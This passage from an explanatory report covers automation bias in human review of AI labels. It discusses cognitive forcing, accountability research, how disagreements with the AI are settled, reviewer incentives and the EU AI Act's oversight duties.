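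The language-learning company Duolingo used this order for *WhoSaidIt*, a dataset in eleven languages. Duolingo labels short sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, so that it can give the characters in its app suitable lines. Its older labels were inconsistent, but relabelling about 195,000 sentences would have cost too much. The researchers instead picked a smaller set, in which a language model disagreed with the old label about twice as often as it agreed. In each language, one trained annotator relabelled the set without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert then checked a random sample and some of the remaining disagreements, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

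Judged against the final labels, the original annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly but had often missed about half of the sentences that deserved one. The model found some of these, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" These figures understate the quality of the annotators' routine work, because the set favoured disputed sentences and the guidelines had changed in the meantime. No annotators saw the model's answers before making their own judgments, so the project can't show how much this order improved the labels.

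Judging first doesn't suit every task. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz of the University of New Hampshire objects that it leaves people without support when they must reduce a long answer to a single score on a complex rubric. Two annotators may read the rubric differently or overlook different facts. People also revise their criteria as they grade, because some criteria occur to them only after they see a particular answer.

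Dietz proposes having experts list the facts that matter for each question and letting an AI search large numbers of answers for them. For a question about a painkiller, an expert might list the maximum dose and the danger of mixing it with alcohol. The experts decide what matters before the AI gives any verdict, and nobody has to read a thousand similar answers. But a list of required facts won't catch an invented side effect, and the AI can report a match where there is none. Dietz doesn't compare the results with those of ordinary grading. Reviewers can also see the AI's evidence without its verdict, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

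Nor does judging first remove the incentive to predict the AI's verdict that an agreement score creates.

### Making people think before they accept

Judging first is one of several designs known as cognitive forcing, which make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known experiment in 2021, with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to decide before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these three groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw each suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy thinking hard.

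Fogliato and colleagues found a different drawback in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer over the task. They may have become anchored on their first answers.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research in which people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that supported deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article reports an association between format and reliance, so the format may not be the only cause of the greater reliance.

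Over months of work, reviewers could find ways around these designs. They could spend a forced wait looking at their phones, or enter a careless first answer to reveal the AI's. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 items also adds more than eight hours. A company could require the wait only for items where a miss would do serious harm. Requiring it only for items the AI is unsure about would be riskier, because reviewers would then get no prompt to think about the AI's confident mistakes.

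### Answering to someone whose views are unknown

The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock found that the effect of accountability depends heavily on what people know about their audience. People who know the audience's views shift toward them. If people don't know those views, and learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, they think harder because they need to anticipate objections from any side.

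Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) produced both reactions in one experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards. The researchers rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 (a single consideration) to 7 (several considerations weighed against each other). They also rated how liberal the stated positions were, from 1 to 7.

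| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position reasoned in the most complex way when they didn't know their audience's views, and shifted toward those views when they did. People who had already stated a position didn't shift noticeably, but if they expected to justify it, their thoughts became simpler as they looked for reasons they had been right.

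The experiment measured how complex people's reasoning was, not whether they were right, and even the highest average was near the bottom of the scale. It still suggests two risks for AI scoring. People shifted their views toward those of a known audience only when they had time to think first, perhaps because they used that time to imagine the audience's point of view. A reviewer who writes out her reasons while knowing how the AI usually rules might talk herself into agreeing with it. A reviewer who must defend a label she has already given may look for ways to justify it instead of checking it for mistakes.

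Professionals also adapt to the people they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting of advertising agency staff, in which accountability could lead staff to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

Holding people accountable has reduced automation bias in some studies but not others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students using an imperfect automated aid made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes than those with the better one, but only when they weren't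 held accountable. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect on professional pilots, perhaps because the pilots already felt accountable for their flying. Experienced reviewers might not respond much either.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two earlier published studies of accountability in work with automation and noted that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last. They may fade, as the effect of monitoring on handwashing did.

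### A design based on this research

A company could tell reviewers before they start that an expert may ask them to explain any judgment. If several experts take turns, reviewers can't learn one person's preferences. On a sample of items, each reviewer would note her evidence, such as the sentence that breaks a rule, then give her label, and only then see the AI's verdict. She could then change her label without penalty, which would give her less reason to defend a mistake.

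Tetlock also told Beck that people need to respect the audience. This favours human experts as scorers, since the caption writers were less pleased by a high score from ChatGPT than by one from a graduate student. The company should still publish its scoring criteria, so that reviewers don't have to guess them.

Nobody seems to have tested this combination on people who oversee an AI. Spending a minute on notes for each of 1,000 items would also take nearly 17 hours, so most companies could do it only on a sample.

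The experts then need to decide whether to score reviewers on their reasoning, their accuracy or both. Tetlock and Mellers discuss this choice for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Judging people on their reasoning (process accountability) protects them from blame for bad luck, but they may put their effort into looking rigorous. Judging them on whether they were right (outcome accountability) leaves them free to find better methods, but it can reward lucky guesses and encourage them to game the measure. Organisations can combine the two. They could base most of a reviewer's score on gold questions and have experts read the reasons behind a random sample of the reviewer's other judgments.

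Tetlock and Mellers also point out that accountability cannot prevent errors where the evidence for the two answers overlaps. It may only change which errors people make. Reviewers therefore need to know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, or they will choose whichever error seems safer for them.

### Settling disagreements

When the reviewer and the AI answer separately, they will disagree more often, and somebody has to decide between them. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 items as good or bad and gets 100 wrong. One reviewer judges each item first and is right 85% of the time, whether or not the AI is. Another sees the AI's label first and, like the scored reviewers in the earlier example, catches 45% of its errors and disputes 3% of its correct labels. An expert settles each disagreement and is right 95% of the time:

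| | Judges first | Sees the AI's label first |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors the reviewer catches | 85 | 45 |
| Correct AI labels she disputes | 135 | 27 |
| Disagreements the expert must settle | 220 | 72 |
| Errors left at the end | 26 | 59 |

Judging first removes 33 more errors but requires 148 more expert decisions, or about 4.5 for each extra error removed. The benefit shrinks if the reviewer and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same items. If the first reviewer caught only 60 of the AI's errors, about 50 errors would remain, and each extra error removed would take about 14 expert decisions.

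The expert shouldn't know which answer came from the AI, since the Greek teachers corrected a harsh score less fully when they thought an AI had given it. The expert also needs a rule for items that stay ambiguous. Duolingo keeps the annotator's label for these items, which prevents the model's label from being accepted by default but may leave some of the annotator's mistakes uncorrected.

Duolingo's annotators also discussed borderline cases and used them to clarify the guidelines. The same guidelines now serve as instructions for the model, and a labelling job that once took about two weeks takes about three hours. Sharing guidelines keeps people and the model consistent, but a mistaken rule will lead both to make the same error, so comparing their labels won't reveal it.

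Appeals let a reviewer contest a score she thinks is wrong. Challenge systems can work at scale, as they have in sport, but no published study seems to have tested appeals against an AI that scores annotators. Managers can easily undermine an appeals system by holding appeals against people, as a NaviHealth supervisor reportedly did when patients contested denials. Reviewers will appeal only when they lose points, so appeals can make scores fairer but won't reveal errors that a reviewer and the AI share.

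### Separating coaching from pay

Feedback that helps a reviewer in private may make her conform once it affects her pay. The ICLR trial showed that optional AI feedback can make reviews clearer when reviewers face no consequences for ignoring it. No published trial seems to have given two groups of reviewers the same AI feedback and tied it to pay for only one of them, so the value of keeping feedback separate from pay is unproven.

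The separation works only if reviewers believe in it. If managers can open the coaching records, reviewers will expect them to look, so the company should restrict access and say who has it. It will also need another way to deal with reviewers who ignore the feedback and keep making mistakes.

A company could also pay reviewers for correcting the AI when an expert confirms they were right. This is only a proposal. Suppose a confirmed correction earns R, a mistaken one costs C, and agreeing with the AI earns nothing. By the same reasoning as for gold questions, a reviewer gains on average by overriding the AI when she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above C/(R + C). If R is four times C, the threshold is 20%. If mistaken corrections cost nothing, she can override every label without losing pay.

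The bonus would depend heavily on luck if the AI made few errors. If the AI is wrong on 2% of items, someone who reviews 500 items will have about ten errors to catch. About a third of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average will catch no more out of ten than a colleague who averages 45%. The bonus should therefore be small or be based on several months' work.

Reviewers could also game the scoring. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. A reviewer could collect easy credit for correcting misspelt values and skip errors that require real understanding. Giving more credit for corrections that prevent more harm would reduce that temptation.

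### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, hiring and criminal justice. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers, the companies that develop these systems, must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

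Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the AI Act's duty on automation bias for requiring awareness of the bias rather than a reduction in it. A provider might try to meet the duty by adding a warning to the manual, but they argue that the Act's demand for effective oversight requires more. The evidence supports their concern. In Skitka's experiment, teaching students about automation bias didn't help them notice events that the automated aid failed to flag.

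The duty is also too narrow because it falls only on providers. They control the interface, but the organisations that use the system control workload, training and staffing, which also affect automation bias. Article 26(2) requires those organisations to assign competent, trained people and support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the article could plausibly be read to include a duty to raise awareness too.

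Enforcement would be difficult. A single mistaken decision can't show that someone was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. A court would probably have to rely on experts, who might use time stamps to check whether overseers had spent long enough on each case. Providers could also try to comply by encouraging overseers to distrust the AI. The resulting false alarms would harm the organisation using the AI and the people the decisions are about.

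Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. They say the gold standard could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A company that measures its catch rate would already be doing much of that testing.

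Following Article 14 doesn't guarantee that a decision counts as human under EU data protection law. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it. An overseer who routinely approves whatever the AI proposes may therefore not be enough to make the decision human.

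The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes AI that evaluates workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their behaviour, so a system that scores annotators in the EU may need human oversight of its own. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

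### Matching remedies to problems

| Problem | Remedy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's label anchors reviewers | Record a judgment before the label appears | Moderate. Experiments support it, but people may then resist good advice |
| Reviewers accept suggestions without thinking | Add a wait, or show suggestions only on request | Moderate for short tasks, unknown for long use |
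| Reviewers need help with hard items | Show the AI's evidence without its verdict | One good experiment, in which the benefit faded with practice |
| Reviewers struggle to score long, complex answers | Have experts list the facts that matter and an AI search for them | Proposal, with no comparison against ordinary grading |
| Reviewers learn to predict the AI's verdict | Score them on gold questions that include AI errors | Strong in theory, little direct testing |
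| Reviewers check too little | Make them answerable in advance to experts whose views they don't know | Mixed. Accountability helped students but not pilots, and neither study used this full design |
| Reviewers don't know about automation bias | Train them | Weak. Students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events |
| The reviewer and the AI disagree | Have an expert decide without knowing which answer is the AI's | Used in practice, but not compared with other methods |
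| The AI marks a correct judgment as wrong | Allow appeals without a penalty | Challenge systems work in sport, but are untested in annotation |
| Feedback turns into pressure to conform | Keep coaching separate from pay | Private coaching made reviews clearer, but the separation is untested |
| Reviewers are reluctant to override the AI | Pay for confirmed corrections and charge for mistaken ones | Proposal only |
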